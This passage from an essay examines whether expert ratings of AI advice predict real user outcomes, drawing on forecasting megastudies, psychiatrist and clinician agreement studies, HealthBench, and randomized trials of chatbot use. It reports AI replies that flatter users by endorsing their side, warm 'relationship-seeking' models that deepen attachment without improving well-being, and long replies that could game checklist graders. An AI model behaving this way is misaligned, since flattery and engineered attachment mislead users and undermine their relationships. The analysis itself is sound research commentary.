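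Collins doubts that we can learn much about ranking from the gym study. Each forecaster saw only three programs, so few could compare similar ones, and a typical program got just five forecasts from practitioners. The measurements were also noisy. With about 1,000 members per program, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 weekly visits or more, and the best program added just 0.40, so even a perfect forecaster might have matched the results poorly.

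Forecasters in the flu study could see the full set of messages, and the laypeople predicted better than the scientists, who did poorly. Neither group picked the most effective message, a pair of texts saying that a shot was "waiting for you". The evidence on the size of the effects is less clear than it appears in the table. In Bowen's analysis, the scientists predicted an average gain of 4.5 points, against a true gain of 2.1, which contradicts Collins's figure. A few extreme forecasts could have raised Bowen's average.

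In the booster study, scientists and laypeople both expected the offer of a free ride to the pharmacy to work best, but it worked no better than the plain reminder. Eight messages are too few to conclude from the correlations that the scientists ranked them better than the laypeople did. A correlation of 0.24 from eight points has a 95% confidence interval of −0.56 to 0.81.

The options were also nearly equal. The best message raised vaccination by 1.20 percentage points and the worst by 0.95. A company that chose the free ride over the best message would have lost about one vaccination per 420 patients, plus the cost of the rides. When two options are this close, a wrong label does little harm, but an AI also learns little from a correct one.

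### Optimism and confidence

Forecasters overestimate effects in many fields. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts made on a public prediction platform for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though their average forecast was still quite informative. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help. Two American "nudge units" ran 126 trials of small changes to government letters and forms. Bowen finds that behavioral scientists expected an average gain of 5.0 percentage points in these trials, but the actual average was 1.6.

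Medical specialists have a similar record. In one test, 137 oncologists forecast whether ongoing cancer trials in their own subspecialties would reach their main goal. Neither the individual forecasts nor the pooled ones were reliable, although the sample of trials was small. Forecasting a trial's success resembles giving a preference label, since such a trial compares a new treatment with an alternative. It is harder, though, because the new treatment has to outperform the alternative by enough to rule out chance. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues found in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* that the researchers in charge were too optimistic about their own trials.

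Giving forecasters better evidence may not fix this. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the results of a field experiment. Telling some of them that a pilot had found no effect did not change their forecasts. Similarly, a counselor who reads that a technique failed in a trial might keep rewarding it.

If forecasters overestimate every option equally, they still rank the options in the same order. But the forecasters in the booster study were especially optimistic about the free ride, and a counselor may overrate replies that use the techniques she was trained in. Optimism also biases forecasters toward intervening rather than leaving someone alone. A counselor who overestimates what advice achieves will prefer a reply that gives advice to one that just answers the question.

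Forecasting studies give mixed evidence on whether labels from more confident raters deserve more weight. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. In the key-pressing study, more confident students and online workers were more accurate, though the relationship was weaker among the academics. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Shrinking all forecasts by the same proportion corrects their size without changing their order, so only the weighting would improve a preference label.

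### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast an experiment's result in seconds, but if the paper was in its training data, it may be recalling the result rather than predicting it. Luke Hewitt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 by including unpublished studies in a test of GPT-4. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the model predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. A 2025 test on field experiments in economics also found that models could predict results, though less reliably when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

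The newest test uses much stronger models. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them about randomized trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 questions from papers released after its training data ended. The table gives average squared errors, which give large errors extra weight.

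| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero for every effect | 0.040 |

The model beat the rule of predicting zero, and that rule had beaten human experts on the gym programs and the nudge-unit trials. But the model was tested on different experiments, and Vivalt compared it with simple rules, not with people.

Vivalt took several precautions against leakage. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported some from the excluded papers but none from the papers in the sample. Finally, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample, since leaked results would probably be among them. The models' forecasts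 for the remaining papers were still more accurate than the average effect.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. A developer could therefore use the width of a model's range to decide which questions need an experiment, though it would be risky to use a human expert's confidence in the same way.

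A forecaster can predict effect sizes well across many different studies and still rank similar options badly. In the booster study, the gap between the best and worst messages was only about 0.01 standard deviations, less than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's median error. The model could still rank such messages well if it made the same error about all of them, because a shared error wouldn't change their order. We can't tell from Vivalt's averages whether the model's errors would be shared in this way.

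Training on real outcomes can make a model better at predicting what people do. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small open model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before training. But a model can predict that distribution well without predicting how a treatment changes it. If 60% of people agree with a statement after one message and 62% after another, a model that predicts 61% for both is off by only one percentage point each time, but its predictions don't show which message works better. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point.

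### From an average effect to one reply

A single reply probably changes less than four weeks of reminders and rewards, and small differences are harder to rank. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the effects of two replies and $\sigma$ the typical size (standard deviation) of a rater's error in judging that difference. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the rater picks the better reply with probability

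$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With an invented error of 0.20 standard deviations, a rater is right 69% of the time when the replies differ by 0.10, but only 54% when they differ by 0.02. Averaging 25 raters with independent errors would bring the second figure back up to 69%, though it would not remove a mistake they all share.

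Effects also vary between contexts. In the talk *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt said that someone who predicts a study's effect from earlier evaluations elsewhere can expect to miss by more than 100% of the effect. The ranking of treatments may be more consistent across contexts than the size of their effects. In the booster study, Milkman and colleagues compared the eight messages' effects across 16 groups of patients, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and insurance. The average correlation between groups was 0.72, so messages that worked better for one group tended to work better for others.

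But those messages were almost the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one user. The counselor in the debt example knows about the sister and the $2,000, which someone forecasting an average effect would not know. These details could help her forecast, but forecasters can also misjudge how effects differ between people. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats, and they overestimated the effects more for Democrats.

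The experiments also cover short periods. Only 8% of the gym programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, so the forecasts provide little evidence about whether experts can predict which advice will still help a year later.

In one respect, these experiments probably understate how well experts would rate replies. Bowen points out that scientists tend to study questions without obvious answers. Nobody would run a megastudy on whether to tell a user to stop taking insulin, but a model in training may well produce that reply, and any doctor would rank it last. Expert labels should be most reliable when one of the two replies is plainly dangerous. When both replies to a common question are sensible, a company with many users could assign them at random and compare the outcomes.

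## Experts rating AI replies: how far they agree and what their ratings miss

Experts who forecast the result of an experiment eventually find out whether they were right, but a counselor who scores an AI's replies rarely does. Researchers have mostly checked the reliability of such ratings, which is whether a second expert would give the same reply the same score. This is easier to check than their validity, which is whether the scores measure what the developer wants to know, such as how a reply will affect the user.

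Disagreement between experts limits their average accuracy. If two counselors make opposite yes-or-no predictions about 30 of 100 conversations, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. But experts can also agree and all be wrong. In 1990, a panel of trauma counselors might well have agreed that debriefing accident victims would help them, though later trials generally found that it didn't.

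### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far psychiatrists agree about AI replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on subjects from ADHD to suicide, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm.

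The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{reply}}}{V_{\text{reply}} + V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{rater}}$ is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others on every reply, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else, including disagreement about which replies are better. In this invented example, two counselors score two batches of four replies:

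| Batch | First counselor's scores | Second counselor's scores | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good replies and two bad ones | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.86 |
| Four fairly good replies | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0.40 |

Suppose two counselors rate two batches of AI replies. The second counselor always scores one point lower, but both rank the replies in the same order. The agreement coefficient could still be half as high for the second batch if its replies are more alike, because the one-point difference would then make up more of the variation in scores. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the raters disagree about quality, that one is stricter, or that the replies differ little in quality.

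The psychiatrists' agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and the coefficient for all the ratings together was 0.27. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 is excellent. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall coefficient to 0.53. By the standard formula, a developer would need about nine psychiatrists per reply to reach 0.75.

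The experts agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and when to see a professional. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview afterward, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. The colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

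The interviews also showed broader differences among the three psychiatrists. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible philosophies of care, and doubt that more rater training would bring their scores closer together.

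The rubric may explain part of the disagreement about boundaries. Its description of a score of 2 combines two faults, lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels well. The strict psychiatrist seems to have graded such replies on the missing disclaimer, while the colleague graded them on whether they overstepped. The two would probably have agreed much more about what the replies contained if they had answered a separate yes-or-no question about each fault. They might still disagree about whether a disclaimer is good for users, but an experiment could test that by adding one to the replies for a random half of users. The result wouldn't settle the question for someone who thinks an AI owes users a disclaimer regardless of its effect.

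Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging such scores produces a compromise that no psychiatrist holds. In training, the strictest psychiatrist's standard could also have almost no influence on the model. A psychiatrist who gives almost every reply a 2 lowers their averages equally, so the other two psychiatrists' scores determine how the replies rank. To avoid this, the developer would have to make sure that some of the replies included the disclaimer.

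Only two of the eight qualities, the severity and likelihood of any harm, are forecasts of consequences. Their coefficients were 0.19 and 0.16, but the replies may not have differed much in harmfulness. The psychiatrist who was strict about boundaries gave average scores of 4.73 and 4.78, which mean almost no harm on a rubric where 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless interpret these scores as showing that this psychiatrist saw the most harm. The other psychiatrists' averages appear to have been less than a point lower, so this may be a case like the second batch in the example.

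The psychiatrists differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a typical score was 0.60 points away from the average. Self-harm followed at 0.57, and ADHD was lowest at 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The replies on dangerous subjects were mostly cautious, so the gap doesn't show that experts disagree about dangerous replies. Still, a single expert will probably give a developer less help in choosing between two cautious replies to a suicidal user than such a serious choice calls for.

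### Why another group agreed far more

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got very different results on the same sensitive subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They were validating VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. An AI model played the users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six clinicians from Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, rated the conversations, with three clinicians on each. They rated five aspects, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The options were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

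Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It works roughly like this:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. Given how often each rating was used, they would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance was about 0.77.

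| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six clinicians from one company |
| Material | Single replies | Whole conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | A form with 30 specific items |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
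| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The psychiatrists' agreement was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, so comparing their 0.27 with the clinicians' 0.77 understates the gap, and the choice of statistic does not explain it.

The conversations in the VERA-MH study varied more in quality, which tends to raise agreement coefficients. About 31% of the ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm". The clinicians also worked for the same employer, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and risk policies may have inflated the measured agreement. Jafari and colleagues had kept their training short because they feared long discussion would produce conformity rather than independent judgment.

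The design of the rating form probably affects clinicians' agreement a great deal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a sequence of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and reports that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another. For instance, clinicians judge whether the chatbot asked the user at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, rather than how well it handled risk. They can answer that by reading the conversation.

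Rating whole conversations may help too, because raters can learn more about the user from them. One of Jafari's psychiatrists said of rating single replies, "I might imagine a different person than you do." But raters can agree about single replies if the question is clear. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two raters from a university counseling program judged 60 single replies, first noting whether a behavior was present and then how strong it was. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 for comforting the user, 0.69 for offering another perspective and 0.40 for endorsing the user's view of events.

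Those three figures suggest that agreement depends mostly on how much interpretation a question requires. Recognizing comfort requires little interpretation, but to recognize endorsement, a rater has to decide whether "that sounds really unfair" expresses sympathy for a feeling or agrees with one side. Nobody has varied the rubric, the training and the material one at a time, so how much each contributed to the gap between 0.15 and 0.77 is unknown.

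A strict rating form can exaggerate small disagreements. In VERA-MH, the worst fault a rater finds determines the whole rating for that aspect, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite extremes. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs. A reward with such jumps could teach a model to satisfy the listed items and ignore everything else.

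The clinicians' agreement score of 0.77 also measures only how consistently they applied a set of rules. Observers could agree perfectly on whether a crisis worker restated what a caller had said, which is part of active listening, but Mishara's study of crisis lines found no relation between active listening and better results. Belli and colleagues write that views of best practice are still changing and that their guidance may change too, perhaps dramatically.

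### How developers use the ratings

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom worked on mental health in the months before October 2025. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' replies and advised on the company's guidelines. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

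The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figure is not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.77 from VERA-MH. If clinicians consider half of all replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and an agreement rate of 74% would be 0.48 after correction. If they consider only one in five undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and the corrected figure falls to 0.19.

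*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update, for which the clinicians advised OpenAI on when ChatGPT should keep short notes about warning signs from earlier conversations and how long it should use them. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test measured how often the model gave the reply OpenAI intended. The result is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether that reply is best for the user.

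OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to build HealthBench, which tests AI replies to medical questions more generally. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), it contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. This avoids the vagueness of a general scale because a physician can list what a good reply to that patient must include. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation.

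An AI model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgments matched physicians' about as well as physicians' judgments matched one another's. By April 2025, OpenAI's newest models also scored higher than physicians who wrote replies themselves. The models may give better answers, but a long reply that covers everything can also score higher on a checklist than a short one that a patient will read and follow.

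AI graders can be very consistent. On VERA-MH, the same AI grader's ratings across five runs had agreement of 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the model. Agreement between the main AI grader and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. But the four AI graders that Bentley and colleagues tried each missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful. If a grader misses the same kind of harm every time, training on its ratings will not discourage that harm. Anthropic's method for relationship advice, in which a copy of Claude grades replies against written principles, could have the same problem.

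### What trained raters notice and users miss

The brother in the debt example liked reply A, which took his side. A trained rater can mark such a reply down if she notices that it sides with the user. Chi and colleagues tested whether ordinary people notice this too. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, once normally, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two AI graders then measured how much each reply comforted, reframed and endorsed.

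The friend and therapist roles both made the AI's replies more comforting. As a friend, the AI endorsed the user's view more often and offered fewer other perspectives, while as a therapist it did the opposite. It agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist. Most of the friend's extra endorsement was measured agreement without stronger emotion, which may make it hard to spot.

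Chi and colleagues then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, with about three adults rating each reply. By majority vote, the adults identified 18 (60%) of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had confirmed, and wrongly reported an endorsement in 14% of the cases where both had found none. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who trained on helpfulness ratings alone would have no reason to discourage the endorsement.

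The 60% figure probably overstates the advantage of training. The two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40), and the 30 confirmed cases are the ones on which they agreed. A third trained rater might have missed some of them, but the study didn't include one. Chi and colleagues also found an agreement of 0.41 between the ordinary raters' average scores and the trained raters' average scores, about the same as between the two trained raters. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

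The raters were also judging replies to strangers. The brother has more to gain from hearing that he is right, so he may be even less likely to notice that the reply favors his side. But he may be right, and as Chi and colleagues point out, agreement can be what someone who has been treated unfairly needs. A counselor who hears only his account can tell that the reply endorses him more easily than she can tell whether he deserves it.

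Chi and colleagues did not measure how endorsement affects people, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an endorsing AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict. Experts can flag a behavior that users often miss and that separate experiments suggest can do harm, which is a stronger basis for a reward than an expert's overall impression.

### Advice from AI and advice from Reddit

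In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked raters directly about the long term. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw the most popular comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. The 161 raters were teachers, human resources staff, coaches, counselors and others whose jobs involve giving advice. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be.

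The raters ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness. For the second ranking, they imagined the person following each piece of advice for several months and judged the long-term benefit. Both AI models' replies ranked above both Reddit comments the first time, and their lead was larger the second time.

In a follow-up with 49 raters, which replies came first depended on the question asked. Kumar and colleagues had an AI model revise the most popular Reddit comments and the GPT-4o replies, either on its own or following suggestions from the earlier raters. Reddit comments revised without suggestions came first overall, but GPT-4o replies also revised without suggestions came first for long-term benefit. So a company that asks counselors which reply is better may get different labels from one that asks which reply will help more over the coming months.

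The wording can thus make a rating more like a forecast, but the study doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. Length may also have influenced the raters. The AI's own revisions lengthened the Reddit comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and these versions came first overall. When the AI followed the earlier raters' suggestions, the comments stayed at about 120 words and came last on both rankings. The longer versions may have contained better advice or only looked more thorough. Following up with people who had received each version would help distinguish between these explanations.

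### No check against what happened to users

None of these studies compared the experts' ratings with what later happened to users, and most had no users to follow. Jafari and colleagues invented the messages, and an AI model played the suicidal users in VERA-MH. The Reddit posts came from real people, but the researchers generated the AI replies for raters to read, not for the people who had asked. OpenAI does have real users. It estimates that its 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure whether users felt better or got help.

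Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether results on their test carry over to real conversations and users' outcomes, and Kumar and colleagues call for long-term trials. Until someone does this work, developers can learn from the ratings what clinicians approve of, and sometimes how consistently, but not how often the reply clinicians prefer is the one that leaves people better off.

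Researchers could check this by having counselors predict the results of randomized trials that compare how users fare after two kinds of reply. Each trial would test only one prediction, so a fair estimate of the counselors' accuracy would take dozens of trials or, as in the megastudies, one very large trial with many kinds of reply.

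## Randomized trials that measured users after they talked to an AI

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to different AI conversations and then measured how they were doing. The researchers did not ask experts to forecast the results, but most of the trials include an earlier judgment of the conversations, such as users' ratings or professionals' grades, that a company could have used to train a model. Comparing these judgments with the later measurements shows how far that training would have gone wrong.

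### Personal advice from GPT-4o

In one trial, professionals graded an AI's advice and researchers followed up with the people who received it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. After participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a personal problem with the AI. These conditions differed in whether the AI was instructed to stress safety, whether it was instructed to suggest specific actions, and whether it could see the participant's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, participants chatted with the AI about a hobby. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up two to three weeks later.

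To protect participants, the researchers built a harm grader. Clinicians, career coaches and family counselors wrote grading rules and graded about 6,700 pieces of AI advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement was low (0.11 to 0.35 after correction for chance), so the researchers dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples, then trained a small language model on the remaining grades. On new examples, the model distinguished safe advice (0 or 1) from clearly harmful advice (3 or 4) 96% of the time but gave the exact grade only 70% of the time.

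During the trial, this grader checked each message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any message the grader flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. These figures exclude any harmful messages the grader missed.

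By the professionals' standard, almost all of the advice was acceptable. At the follow-up, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. Even among people who had called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Nobody checked what they had done, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

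Yet the advice did not leave people better off than the chat about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on matters such as depression, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. (A unit of such a score is usually about one standard deviation.)

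The choice of signal would have changed what a company learned from this trial. A company that rewarded advice users follow would have counted the advice conversations as a success, while one that rewarded mood at the end of the conversation would have pushed the model to change the subject to hobbies, since talking about a problem is less pleasant. Weeks later, users' scores were no better after one kind of conversation than the other.

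The professionals' grades are consistent with this result, because the professionals judged whether advice was harmful, and harmless advice isn't necessarily useful. But the grades would be a poor reward for training an AI to help people. If more than 99.9% of messages pass, nearly every reply gets the same score, so the scores provide almost no information about which replies to reinforce. Such a grader is more useful for filtering out harmful replies.

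### What the null result rules out

The interval is narrow enough that this trial would very probably have detected an effect if the advice had improved general well-being by even 0.10 more than hobby talk did. For comparison, the pooled effect of giving therapists feedback on their clients was 0.15 standard deviations. A single conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem does not seem to improve people's general well-being much more than a conversation with it about a hobby.

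The conversation may still have helped with the problem itself. If the brother in the debt example gets his $2,000 back and stays on good terms with his sister, his sleep and his feelings about his job may not change. A questionnaire about the loan would show the benefit, but the average of ten general questionnaires probably would not.

The trial also had no group that talked to a friend, a counselor, or no one. The hobby conversations were themselves a treatment, since most people in that group followed the AI's suggestions too, and someone who takes up running again may well feel better. Well-being in both groups was back near its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect. But without an untreated group, we can't be sure how participants would have been doing if they hadn't talked to the AI.

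An average near zero could also result from some people gaining while others lost. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this with short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants got clearly worse or crossed the threshold for a likely disorder, and the rates were similar for advice and hobbies. This is evidence against a large increase in harm, although a hobby group of about 250 people is too small to rule out a rise of two or three percentage points. Because the filter blocked the messages that the grader considered harmful, the trial can't show whether those messages would have hurt anyone, so the professionals' predictions of harm remain untested.

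The eight advice conditions provide some of the comparisons between kinds of reply that training needs. Instructions to stress safety or to be specific made no difference to well-being, although they did change the conversations. The safety instruction, for example, led to slightly fewer suggestions. Access to personal information raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08) and raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small and one of several that the researchers tested, but it came from random assignment, and a developer could act on this kind of evidence.

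The same data do not establish that training a model to be persuasive would help users. People who followed the AI's advice improved by 0.11 more than people who did not, but in the hobby group this difference was larger, at 0.17. Following any suggestion may be good for people. It may also be that people who are ready to change something tend both to follow advice and to feel better, in which case rewarding persuasion would achieve nothing.

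### A month with a friendlier model

Many people talk to an AI every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this over a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity, to make the open model Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and showed interest in a bond with the user, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

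The trials included 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Within each trial, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional subjects or British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the month-long trial.

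| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation (0 to 100) | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference |

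After one conversation, users rated the warmer models much higher than the cold ones. A company that collected only those ratings would have overestimated the warmer models' lasting appeal almost threefold. The gap later narrowed, partly because people tired of the warm models and partly because they came to like the cold ones. If it kept narrowing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 12 more conversations, but nobody measured that.

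Waiting four weeks to collect the ratings would have reduced the error but not eliminated it. The warm models still had higher ratings in the twentieth conversation, although they had not measurably improved users' health.

Attachment rose as enjoyment fell. In the last week, users were sadder about conversations ending than they had been in the first, and the increase was steeper with the warm models. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Kirk and colleagues also found that, over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person follows this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one.

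The moderately warm version got the best ratings and also produced the most attachment, so training on immediate ratings would push a model toward that level of warmth. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway to that level.

The results were similar for conversation topic. People who discussed emotional matters initially liked the AI about four points more than those who discussed politics, but after a month their emotional health was worse by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. They were also doing about as well as people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have taken up time without doing harm. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study.

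*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. They found no significant effect of either the voice or the subject on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Before the trial, one might have predicted that a lifelike voice would relieve loneliness, or that it would make people dependent. With nine groups of about 109 people, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as Kirk's 0.06.

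The factors that the researchers controlled had no detectable effect in this trial. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whatever condition they were assigned to. But they chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as the one about praise in therapists' messages. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, or chatbots may make people lonelier.

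### Effects on other people

An AI that endorsed people's side also got better ratings in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict, read one AI reply, and then wrote to the other person. Among those who read an endorsing reply, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one. Writing a message is closer to behavior than answering a questionnaire, but the recipient was imaginary. The effects were smaller in participants' own conflicts, where the endorsing AI reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 10%, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined ones. Raters who judge replies to strangers are also considering situations that aren't their own, so they may overestimate how much one reply will change a user's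 mind.

People thought less of a reply when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much. Their trust in a reply was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on them. Some participants called the endorsing AI objective or fair, even though it only repeated their own views.

A trained rater could have predicted the problem from the transcripts, because the endorsing AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Raters tend to agree on whether a reply does something this specific, and a developer could reward it without waiting weeks for an outcome.

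Two features of the experiments limit what a developer should conclude. The researchers compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, and had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. In the imagined conflicts, readers of the original stories had agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologize may not have been in the wrong.

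AI advice may also affect whether people turn to one another for advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received no information about its users, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile that the researchers had made from a long survey. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful.

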